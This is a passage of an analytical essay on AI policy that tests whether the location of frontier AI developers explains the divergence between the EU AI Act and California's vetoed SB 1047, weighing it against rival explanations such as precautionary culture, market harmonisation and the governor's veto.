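# Does the home jurisdiction of frontier AI developers explain why EU and US rules diverged?

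## The two laws and where frontier developers are based

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law on the sale and use of AI, adopted in 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but one chapter places binding duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. In the same year the California legislature passed a bill on powerful models, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Congress had passed no comparable law, so at the end of 2024 the United States, where most of these companies are based, had no statute placing such duties on them.

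A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Three of the best known, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have their headquarters in California. The EU's closest counterpart, the French start-up Mistral, was about eight months old when EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. According to the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, governments regulate frontier developers less strictly when the developers are based in their jurisdiction, and this imbalance explains why EU and US rules diverged.

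### How the EU and California make law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, then amend the proposal. Both must approve the same text, which they usually settle with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. For a law such as the AI Act, the Council needs the votes of 15 member states that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority of four or more states with over 35% of the population can stop the law. No single government has a veto, and even the three largest member states need a fourth to block a law.

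A California bill must pass through committees and a floor vote in one chamber of the legislature and then in the other, as CalMatters' online bill record, *SB 1047* (2024), shows. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, according to the timeline in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate approved the final version a day later. The governor can then sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision at the end of that session, with a deadline of 30 September. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

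The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it did not do so here. An override needs 54 of the 80 Assembly members, and FastDemocracy lists 48 in favour of the bill.

These different procedures may explain some of the gap between the two outcomes, regardless of how many developers were based on each side. In California the governor vetoed a bill that majorities in both chambers had backed, so a company that opposed it could stop it by persuading one person. In the EU a company with a sympathetic home government still needed that government to find several allies.

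### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act calls a model that people can use for many different tasks a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), and the company that develops it and puts it on the market its provider. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets basic duties for all providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and the results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

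Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models in the Act's stricter tier.

That stricter tier is for GPAI models "with systemic risk", which roughly means risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, a model falls into the tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations commonly counted to measure how much computing power went into a model. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can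 amend the threshold as technology changes.

*Article 55* places four further duties on providers in the systemic-risk tier. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack. They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). The duties in both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025.

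Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds documents or denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million, or 3%, while one with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €15 million, or 15%. The formula sets no lower ceiling for young European companies, though the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and can set it well below the maximum.

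### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was about catastrophe, would have covered a model if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million at average market prices. It would also have covered a company that further trained such a model, if the extra work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds by annual regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, while the cost floors would have remained.

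The threshold was ten times the EU's. Wiener's office, on a California State Senate web page, described the models in scope as substantially more powerful than any system then existing, and their makers as a "handful" of very large developers.

The bill centered on "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar losses from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

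Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol with tests for critical harm. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and appoint senior staff to ensure that employees followed it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

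Other duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state's Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. They could not have prevented employees from telling the state about concerns over compliance or critical harm, or punished them for doing so. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model within scope.

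The Attorney General could sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek court orders, damages and punitive damages, and the bill set no figure for either kind of damages.

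SB 1047 was narrower than the AI Act, but it went further on several points for the largest developers. *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, from ABC News, described the bill as less comprehensive than Europe's regulations. That is right about breadth, since the AI Act covers copyright, transparency and many uses of AI that SB 1047 left alone, and its lower threshold takes in more models. But the AI Act's GPAI articles do not contain SB 1047's compulsory annual outside audit, shutdown requirement or flat ban on release above a level of risk. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis would predict a milder draft in California, and the two texts do not fit that prediction. Both were demanding, so theிdifference to explain is why only one became law.

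Wiener reported that both chambers had agreed on the bill's definition of AI in close consultation with EU officials so that it would match the AI Act's definition.

### Two rules for whoever sells

The AI Act is a market-access rule, so under *Article 2* it applies to every provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. OpenAI in San Francisco and Mistral in Paris have the same duties for the same class of model. A company cannot avoid these duties by putting the model inside another product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models used in internal processes if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the Union.

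One duty does depend on where a provider is based. Providers from outside the EU and its close economic partners must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *The EU AI Act* (2024). This administrative burden is small compared with the Act's other duties.

SB 1047 was less explicit. It defined a developer by who trained the model and set no location requirement. Y Combinator, a start-up investor in San Francisco, argued that companies outside California would therefore escape the burden and innovation would move away. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, on the same principle as the state's data privacy law. When OpenAI suggested in August that companies would leave, he called this a "tired argument", as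 Fortune (2024) reported, and repeated that firms serving Californians would have to comply wherever they were based.

Wiener wrote the bill and had every reason to read it this way. The bill never took effect, so no court examined the question, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct in another. His reading is still the natural one for a company that sells a model to Californians, and it makes the bill a market-access rule in practice.

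The texts differ more in when their duties begin. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although a provider that launches a systemic-risk model must also address risks from the model's development. SB 1047's duties would have applied before the first training run, when there was no product to sell.

Both sets of duties applied to developers that served the market, wherever they were based, so a developer could not escape them just by moving its head office. It would also have had to give up its customers in the EU or California. This somewhat weakens the exit threat, a company's warning that it will move away or withhold products if a rule passes. It also means that location cannot explain the difference through legal coverage, since foreign and local developers were equally bound. If location mattered, it did so through politics, by affecting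 whom lawmakers listened to and whose jobs and tax payments they thought they were putting at risk.

### What counts as a developer's home

A developer's home jurisdiction here means the state, country or union where it has its headquarters and most of its staff and tax base. For OpenAI and Anthropic, all three are in San Francisco. Other companies have them spread across more than one jurisdiction, and each gives a government a different reason to care about the company.

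The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. However, the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and Switzerland and Singapore have more of them per head. Neither country is known for a frontier developer of its own, so counting where researchers work is different from counting where frontier developers are based.

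Data centres are built where land and electricity are available. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) records 5,427 of them in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That total includes data centres that are never used to train frontier models, and a company can rent computing power far from its own offices. A country that hosts data centres gets construction work and problems with its electricity grid, but its government does not necessarily gain any influence over the developers that use them.

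Foreign investment further complicates the division of developers by home jurisdiction. Andreessen Horowitz, the Californian venture capital firm that Wiener was answering along with Y Combinator, led a funding round for Mistral in December 2023. Mistral remains French under the definition above, but part of the profit from its success would go to California.

Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. Its founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its own Californian research group under the present name. The laboratory still has its headquarters in London, but its parent company has its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States. Under the definition, the developer's home is California, because the parent company decides what to release and would pay any fine. British ministers may instead treat the laboratory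 as the developer, which would make Britain home to one of the strongest in the world. That difference matters when comparing governments, but it matters much less for the contrast between the EU and the United States, because Britain left the EU in 2020.

### How many developers, and where

The most recent counts by country cover 2025. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of the Stanford survey, gives the number of "notable" models each country produced that year.

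| Country | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 31 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| Canada | 1 |
| France | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |

These figures are second-hand, so a difference of one or two models shouldn't count as evidence, but the overall pattern is still clear enough. France, with one model, is the only EU member among the countries that Data Party THU names.

The same summary lists 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 7 from Anthropic. Those 38 models come from three companies with headquarters in California, and they make up about three-quarters of the American total if Google's models count as American. Nearly all of Google's models must be counted that way, because Britain's total is only one. Counting all 12 as British would make the United Kingdom the third-largest producer in the world, so it matters whether DeepMind's models count as British or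 American.

Notable models are a wider class than frontier models, because a model can be notable for its influence or novelty without being among the most capable. Counting them also makes a company that releases many variants look larger than one that releases a single model. Stanford HAI found that the most capable American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. By that measure, the frontier is in the US and China, not the EU.

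A different number had more influence in the politics. Newsom (2024) wrote near the top of his veto message that California "is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies". He did not name a source. The annual Forbes AI 50, a list of promising private AI companies, is a plausible one because it also has 50 entries, but the message does not confirm this. If so, the count would exclude Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, and include many firms that only build products on other companies' models.

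Whatever the list was, 50 companies is far more than the "handful" that Wiener's office expected the bill to cover. The figure therefore reflects how much AI business the governor thought California had to lose, and is a poor guide to how many firms would have had duties. It is still relevant to the hypothesis, because a governor may worry about a whole local industry even when a bill covers only its largest members, and he mentioned the industry first.

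The EU settled its law in 2023 and Newsom made his decision in 2024, so counts for 2025 are only a rough guide to the imbalance that already existed when those choices were made.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

People who explain the two outcomes by location can mean claims of quite different strength.

The boldest claim is that the EU could adopt binding duties only because it hosted so few frontier developers. On this view, the GPAI chapter would not exist if five companies of OpenAI's size had been headquartered in Paris and Munich. One jurisdiction that hosts many developers and still binds them would disprove the claim as a general rule. California comes close. Both chambers of its legislature passed SB 1047, and although the governor vetoed it, a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers.

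A more modest claim is that local developers weaken or delay laws but do not determine whether they are adopted. The evidence would be successive drafts in which duties shrink, thresholds rise or deadlines slip after a local company objects. This claim applies to the EU as much as to California, because even one local developer can influence a government. It is hard to test because foreign companies lobby too, so a draft that softens after both groups complain does not show that location mattered. Showing that would require evidence that local firms obtained something that foreign firms asked for and did not get.

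The last version concerns a law's thresholds and exemptions. A market-access rule formally applies to all sellers alike, but a threshold or exemption can leave local firms out. The AI Act places few duties on developers of smaller, open-source models and its full set on developers of very large closed models. In 2023 that distinction suited a young European company better than a large American one. This does not show that anyone drew it for that purpose, because a lawmaker who cared only about the most dangerous models might have drawn the same lines. Those lines also spare small open-source developers in America and China.

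SB 1047, by contrast, set a high threshold that would have exempted all but a few companies worldwide, most of them Californian. That bill failed, while the EU passed a law that fell mainly on foreign firms. All three versions predict this result, so it cannot show which of them, if any, is true.

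## Why the location of developers might shape the rules, and the rival explanations

Several mechanisms could lead a government to go easier on the developers it hosts. The government stands to lose if they do badly, and they can make officials aware of this. Foreign companies can also use some of these mechanisms, which therefore support the home-jurisdiction hypothesis less than they first appear to.

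### Costs that fall on a few firms

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups so often beat large ones in politics. When a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone with the same interest gains, including those who paid nothing. Each member of a large group therefore does best to leave the work to others, and the campaign may never start. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Olson's dictionary entry on the theory, *collective action* (2008), calculates that each member gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

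In an invented example, a safety rule would cost each of four developers $50 million and be worth $10 to each of 40 million residents. Its total benefit would be $400 million and its total cost $200 million, so a government that compared only the totals would adopt it. But any one developer would gain by spending $10 million to stop it, even if the other three contributed nothing. No resident would gain from spending more than $10 to defend it, and $10 wouldn't change the outcome.

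Olson also described the extreme case of a "group of one", a large firm with an interest in a rule that affects nobody else. Such a firm has no free-rider problem, and he noted that Washington had plenty of lawyers, former officials and retired members of Congress who would help it for a fee. But he did not think business always wins. In his view, the general business associations, which speak for thousands of firms with different interests, had no more power than the main trade union federation or the doctors' association. A bill that covers only a handful of AI developers should therefore meet better-organised opposition than a law that puts small costs on every company that uses AI.

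The theory depends on how many firms bear the cost of a rule, so it applies equally to OpenAI and Google when they lobby in Brussels and in Sacramento, California's capital. It explains why developers fight rules whose costs fall on a few firms, but not why they would win more often at home. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis therefore also needs a reason for officials to listen to developers more there.

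### Jobs and tax revenue

Employment and taxes are the most obvious reason that the location of developers might shape the rules. If a rule makes a developer smaller, the jurisdiction where it is based loses wages, income tax and business for local suppliers, while a jurisdiction that has only the developer's customers loses little of this.

Governments sometimes compete for companies by regulating lightly. In a review of Anu Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, calls this the "Delaware effect", after the state known for its company-friendly law. It contrasts this with the "California effect", in which a state sets strict rules on matters such as pollution or privacy. California's record fits poorly with the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, because the state adopted data protection rules similar to the EU's while it was home to Google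 and Facebook, which had some of the most to lose from them.

Ireland is a better example of the pressure that jobs can exert. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters there, so the Irish regulator is responsible for much of the enforcement of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, against them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved in 2021. The law is the same throughout the EU, so a slow regulator in the host country looks like a favour to the companies. But the regulator may also have been overloaded, since it received about a fifth of all the complaints that national regulators passed to one another. Luxembourg had a similar motive for leniency because it hosts Amazon's European headquarters,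 but it fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021.

### The exit threat

A company can pressure any government whose residents use its product by threatening to withhold it, even if the company has no staff there, whereas a threat to move works only on the government that hosts it.

In 2024 Meta decided not to release an advanced AI model in the EU, complaining of "unpredictable" regulators, and Apple delayed its new AI features there over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a 2024 paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano treat both decisions as signs of a real risk that companies will avoid Europe. Both decisions came after negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act, and neither company was objecting mainly to that law. They still show that a government with few AI developers at home can come under pressure from foreign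 ones. Having few may even increase the pressure, because users have fewer local products to turn to.

The more revenue a company would lose by carrying out the threat, the less an official should believe it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%, and that the EU's share was probably at least 15%. Few companies would abandon a market of that size for good, but delaying a product for some months costs far less, so a threat to delay is easier to believe.

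### Personal access to officials

Executives who live near the officials who regulate them may meet them socially, donate to their campaigns and hire their former staff. They may also be easier to reach when an official has a technical question. This influence leaves few records, so researchers usually measure lobbying budgets instead.

Siegmann and Anderljung compared lobbying spending by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The five companies reported about €22.5 million a year in the EU and $63.5 million in the United States in 2020 (about €56 million at the time), roughly two and a half times as much. The difference is weak evidence of access, because a company may spend more where it has allies and the money achieves more, or where it expects trouble. The American figure also comes from disclosures to the US Senate, so it is little evidence of access to California's governor.

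In a 2023 interview with Géopolitique, *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, Columbia University law professor Bradford said that the industry's persistent lobbying had sustained the American distaste for regulation over the years. If she is right, a local industry can affect a law without lobbying against it, because lawmakers already share the industry's view of what government should do.

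### The national champion

A government may also protect a domestic company because it hopes the company will compete worldwide. Such a company, known as a national champion, can win ministers' support even if it is too small to matter for jobs or tax revenue, as Mistral's lobbying in 2023 suggests.

A government that hopes to build a national champion may want weak rules for everyone, so that the young company can grow. Or it may want strict rules for the largest companies, which would hold back foreign rivals while leaving the young company alone. The two approaches differ in overall strictness, but both lead to exemptions for companies of the champion's size.

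Bradford denies that the EU regulates to protect its own firms. According to the Cato Institute's review, she points to the EU's tough competition rules, which it has used to punish member states for subsidising their champions, and argues that fines on Google and Amazon have mostly helped smaller American competitors. The review accepts some of this, with Airbus as an exception, but notes increasing talk in the EU of a protective industrial policy. Studies of past fines and court cases can help show whether the EU treats foreign firms more harshly than its own.

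### A prediction from 2022

In a report on whether the AI Act would influence rules elsewhere, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the United States to regulate AI less strictly than the EU, partly because the five large technology companies were "more influential in United States politics than in EU politics". They also thought that smaller countries would be more likely to copy EU rules if they had no large domestic AI companies to oppose the rules, which applies the home-jurisdiction hypothesis to the rest of the world. Their report predates both ChatGPT and the drafting of SB 1047.

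Their main prediction came true, but they based it mostly on public opinion and regulatory tradition, and only partly on the influence of local companies. They also thought California was the most plausible American state for EU-style rules because it had already followed the EU on data protection, even though the location of developers alone would have made it the least likely.

### A small model

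A simple model shows how the mechanisms fit together and where they pull against each other. A government chooses how strict its rules on AI developers should be, and *s* stands for that strictness. The government wants to make the following quantity as large as possible:

10*s* − *s*²/2 − 2*hs*²

The first term is the benefit to residents from safer AI. The second is the cost that strict rules impose on the jurisdiction regardless of where developers are based, such as enforcement. The third is the part of the developers' own costs, 2*s*² in total, that the government cares about, which is the share *h* that falls at home. A government with no local developers (*h* = 0) ignores these costs, while one that hosts every developer (*h* = 1) counts them in full.

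The government does best at the point where a little more strictness adds as much cost as benefit, so 10 − *s* − 4*hs* = 0, which gives *s* = 10/(1 + 4*h*). If 5% of developers' costs fall at home, the government chooses a strictness of 8.3. If 65% do, it chooses 2.8. The two governments in this example choose very different levels of strictness even though they care equally about safety and face the same technology.

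The second value of *h* is close to California's share of leading AI companies, as given in Newsom's veto message. But that share is based on a count of companies, and nobody has measured how the costs of these rules would divide between jurisdictions, so the numbers are only illustrative.

In the formula, a local company also matters most where there are few others. Raising *h* from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the chosen strictness by about 1.2, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.70 lowers it by less than 0.2. By this reasoning, one serious new developer in Europe could change EU policy more than another one in California would change policy there. The result depends on the assumed shape of the cost terms, but it is a reason not to dismiss Mistral for its small size.

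The model can also include products that foreign firms withhold. Suppose local users lose *w* in benefits from these products for each unit of strictness, so the government also subtracts *ws*. The best choice becomes (10 − *w*)/(1 + 4*h*). With *w* at 5 and *h* still at 0.05, it falls from 8.3 to 4.2. A government with almost no developers of its own then regulates about half as strictly as before, because foreign firms can withhold products its residents want.

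A government hoping for a future champion acts as if *h* were larger than it is. If today's share is 0.05 but ministers plan for 0.30, they choose 4.5. The companies that exist today would not be enough to explain such caution.

So the home-jurisdiction hypothesis does not simply predict that fewer developers mean stricter laws. A jurisdiction with few developers bears a smaller share of the costs of regulation, which favors strict laws, but the threat of withheld products and the hope of a domestic champion can offset much of that effect. Including these two concerns makes the hypothesis more realistic but also easier to defend after the fact, since its supporters can cite either to explain a weak law in a country without developers. They need separate evidence that officials had those concerns at the time.

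Another government with an *h* of 0.05 might value each unit of strictness at 3.3 instead of 10, perhaps because its voters are less worried about risk. It would then choose 2.8, the same as the government that hosts most of the industry. A difference in location, a difference in values or both could therefore explain why one law is strict and another is lax.

### A more cautious regulatory culture

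Many scholars of regulation would first attribute the divergence to a difference in values. In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) compared five decades of American and European rules on health, safety and the environment. The American rules were generally stricter from 1960 until about 1990, when the European rules became stricter.

Siegmann and Anderljung summarise the causes he gave. Public demand for strict rules rose in the EU and fell in the United States, partly because earlier American rules had worked. Regulation also became a partisan issue in the United States. A Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and another, Donald Trump, later called for its abolition. American agencies began to require formal risk assessments with a high degree of scientific certainty, while the EU wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht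 Treaty. This principle lets governments act before the evidence is complete.

The main support for this explanation is that it also accounts for EU laws outside AI. The AI Act looks like a continuation of the EU's many laws on chemicals, food and personal data, and the EU regulated chemicals even though it has a large chemical industry of its own. Someone who knew only this record could have predicted in 2019 that the EU would regulate AI first, without knowing where any developer was based.

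Bradford's book *Digital Empires* puts the contrast in more political terms. She distinguishes an American model driven by markets, a Chinese model driven by the state and a European model driven by rights (interview with Hendrix, *Digital Empires*, 2023). Under the American model, government leaves companies free to innovate and steps in mainly for national security (ProMarket, *Digital Empires*, 2024). Her example in the Hendrix interview was Section 230, a law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. The European model aims to protect people from companies as well as from the state. It balances free speech against other rights, such as privacy and dignity (Knight First Amendment Institute, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*).

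American official guidance fits her account. In 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. Public opinion fits it less well. When surveys asked whether robots and AI need careful management, 88% of Europeans and 82% of Americans agreed, a gap that seems too small to explain why one side legislated and the other did not. The gap is wider in two 2019 polls that Siegmann and Anderljung quote, but those polls asked different questions. In one, 64% of respondents said that the EU had not regulated the big technology companies enough. In the other, an American poll, 48% wanted more regulation of them.

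Other scholars doubt that Europe is more cautious overall. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge this doubt but consider the difference real for product safety, the field the AI Act is modelled on. A harder question is what "culture" explains if it could reverse around 1990. Something must have changed it, possibly a powerful local industry. Bradford's remark about lobbying allows for this, so the cultural explanation and the home-jurisdiction hypothesis overlap.

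Causation may also run the other way, with strict rules keeping developers out of Europe. The Cato Institute's review blames excessive regulation for much of the EU's failure to compete with American technology. If so, the small number of European developers is partly a result of EU regulation, not simply a cause of it. Bradford disagrees. She told Hendrix that Europe lacks large technology companies because its digital market is still divided by language and law, its venture capital is scarce, its bankruptcy laws punish failure and it attracts fewer talented immigrants. If she is right, the location of developers has causes other than regulation and could have influenced the law. That helps the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, although she was not defending it.

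The European model is not fixed either. In *Digital Empires*, a 2025 reply to reviews of her book, Bradford wrote that the EU was losing confidence in its model because of worries about competitiveness. Culture alone does not easily explain such a quick loss of confidence.

### Preventing 27 national laws

The EU also had a legal reason to act that California lacked. It exists in large part to maintain a single market, and a company cannot sell one product across the EU if each member state sets its own requirements. Without a common law, the EU might have had 27 national ones. The Commission therefore listed preventing "market fragmentation" among its purposes for the AI Act.

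Data protection had followed this path. Germany and other countries passed national laws, the EU set common aims in 1995 but let each state implement them differently, and the GDPR removed most of the differences in 2018. With AI, the Commission tried to go straight to the last stage. Siegmann and Anderljung describe its 2021 proposal as "maximum harmonisation", meaning member states may not add stricter rules on the matters it covers.

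The wish for a single market favoured the AI Act in Europe but was an argument against California's SB 1047. The bill would have added one state's rules to a country with no federal ones, and only Congress could have set a common standard. The wish for a single market explains a good deal about why the EU legislated at all, and this explanation doesn't depend on where developers are.

Harmonisation does much less to explain how strict the law was, because a weak common rule prevents national laws just as well as a demanding one. It can even lower standards, since some governments might have gone further alone.

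Lee-Makiyama and Lozano go further, claiming that large members such as France and Germany need binding EU law because smaller ones, including Ireland, Sweden and Estonia, would otherwise compete for local jobs by using flexible rules or lax enforcement to attract foreign investment. On their account, the home-jurisdiction effect would exist between EU member states, and the AI Act would be an attempt to suppress it.

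### A bill already under way when ChatGPT arrived

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the Council had already been working on the AI Act since the Commission proposed it in April 2021. EU lawmakers who became worried about powerful models could amend that bill, while members of the US Congress had to draft one from scratch.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano call ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" for European capitals and say it sped up a process that might otherwise have failed. The earlier drafts give this explanation some support. The Commission's original proposal did not class foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose AI models) as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung also report that in 2022 the Council was considering a version in which only the company that used a general system for a high-risk purpose would have to ensure that the system complied.

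Europe had few frontier developers in both 2021 and 2023, but over that period the duties on developers grew from almost nothing to a chapter of their own. Because the industry's location barely changed, it cannot by itself explain the new duties, whereas the shock of ChatGPT can. Location may still have mattered if a large European industry would have stopped lawmakers from acting on their worries.

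Timing explains California's case less well. SB 1047 passed both chambers within seven months of its introduction, so a late start didn't prevent the legislature from acting. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano add that European politicians wanted to show voters a finished AI law in the spring 2024 elections. That could have hurried the final votes, but negotiators had settled the main terms before those campaigns.

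### One governor and many governments

The simplest explanation for SB 1047's failure is that Governor Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, few people would now be asking why California was more lenient than the EU. A theory about whole economies may therefore be poorly suited to explaining one person's decision.

Collective decisions also spread the blame. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that political accountability for digital laws is almost absent in the EU, because these laws are compromises between several institutions, 27 governments and party groups that most citizens have never heard of. If the AI Act damages the economy, voters will not know whom to punish. A governor who signs a bill can be blamed for it personally, so he has more to fear if the rule goes wrong. That would make him cautious even in a state with no AI industry.

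On the other hand, many governments find it harder to reach a shared decision because more of them can object. Under this explanation, the number of decision-makers could have either helped or hindered the AI Act. The explanation also leaves out Congress, which never got as far as a veto. Bradford blames political dysfunction there, and told Hendrix that Congress had failed to act even though Americans no longer trusted the technology companies.

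The veto is also compatible with the home-jurisdiction hypothesis. California's constitution gave Newsom the power to stop the bill, and concern for a local industry is one possible reason he used it. What he and others said and did at the time is better evidence of his reasons than the constitution is.

### The ECIPE paper's two answers

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano give the same count of leading AI companies in California as Newsom did, but reject location as the explanation. They write that looking only at the economic structure of California and Europe gives "an untruthful depiction" of why one law failed and the other passed.

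They blame the design of SB 1047 instead. Supporters presented it as a check on the power of large technology companies, but the text dealt only with extreme disasters, and existing law already covered most of the harms that worried people. Doing nothing also posed no clear risk to California, whereas the EU's market might fragment without common rules. The EU also needed binding law to restrain its member governments, some of which have a recent history of dictatorship and mass surveillance. This last point applies to the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring by public authorities, but it has little bearing on the duties of companies that train large models.

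When they discuss Europe, however, they do use economic structure, referring to the "well-known motive" of EU industrial planners to slow AI development so that Europe can catch up with the United States and China. A government can have that motive only if the leading companies are elsewhere. They therefore accept the part of the home-jurisdiction hypothesis that says a lack of local developers makes the EU strict, but deny that an abundance of them made California lenient.

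Those two positions are compatible, since the EU and California could have acted for different reasons. But the evidence for both is weak. The paper presents the EU's motive as common knowledge and cites no official who expressed it. For California, it treats opposition from leading Democrats as a sign that the technology lobby was not the only factor. Those it names include Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who all represented districts in or around San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Eshoo and Khanna warned that the bill would stifle innovation there. The industry's location explains their opposition at least as easily as the bill's faults do.

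### What each explanation predicts

The explanations all predict a strict EU and a more lenient United States but differ in the details, so only the details can help distinguish them. The table lists the wish to slow foreign rivals separately from the home-jurisdiction hypothesis because a government can regulate local firms lightly without wanting to harm foreign ones.

| Explanation | Who objects | Whom the text spares | What happens as local firms grow | Which other governments regulate |
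|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-jurisdiction hypothesis | Developers everywhere, but officials give way mainly to local ones | Local developers, through thresholds or exemptions | Rules soften or start later | Those with few developers and little hope of a champion |
| Wish to slow foreign rivals | Foreign developers; local ones stay quiet or approve | Local developers that are trying to catch up | Strict rules lose their purpose once local firms have caught up | Those with local firms some way behind the leaders |
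| Precautionary culture | Businesses in general, local and foreign | Makers of low-risk products, wherever they are based | Little changes | Those that are also strict on food, chemicals and privacy |
| Preventing 27 national laws | Member states that prefer their own rules or attract firms with light ones | Nobody on grounds of origin | The common law stays, though its strictness may change | Unions and federations whose members have begun to legislate |
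| A bill already under way | Anyone who thinks the new duties are rushed | Makers of systems that were not in the news at the time | Little changes; rules may loosen as alarm fades | Those with an AI bill before their legislature in 2023 |
| One governor's veto | Anyone who can persuade the governor | No particular group | The result depends on who holds office | Those where no single official can block a law, or where that official agrees |

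## Evidence from other industries: does the EU treat foreign firms more harshly?

The EU has passed only one law on frontier developers, and one law can't show whether it habitually treats foreign companies worse than its own. Competition policy offers many more cases. The Commission reviews hundreds of mergers a year, and a recent EU law on digital platforms applies almost entirely to American companies. In the car industry, by contrast, many of the companies with most to lose from strict rules were European.

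### Thousands of merger decisions

Companies with large enough sales in Europe must notify the Commission before they merge, even if both are foreign. Officials then have 25 working days to approve the deal, approve it with conditions (such as the sale of a division), or open a longer investigation that can end in a ban. Bans are rare. *Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 4,700 notifications between September 1990 and June 2011. The Commission approved about 90% of them without conditions and prohibited 21.

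The charge of protectionism rests mainly on a few famous cases. In 1997 the Commission made Boeing give up exclusive supply contracts before it could merge with McDonnell Douglas, which American critics saw as a favour to Airbus. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although the US Department of Justice had approved it.

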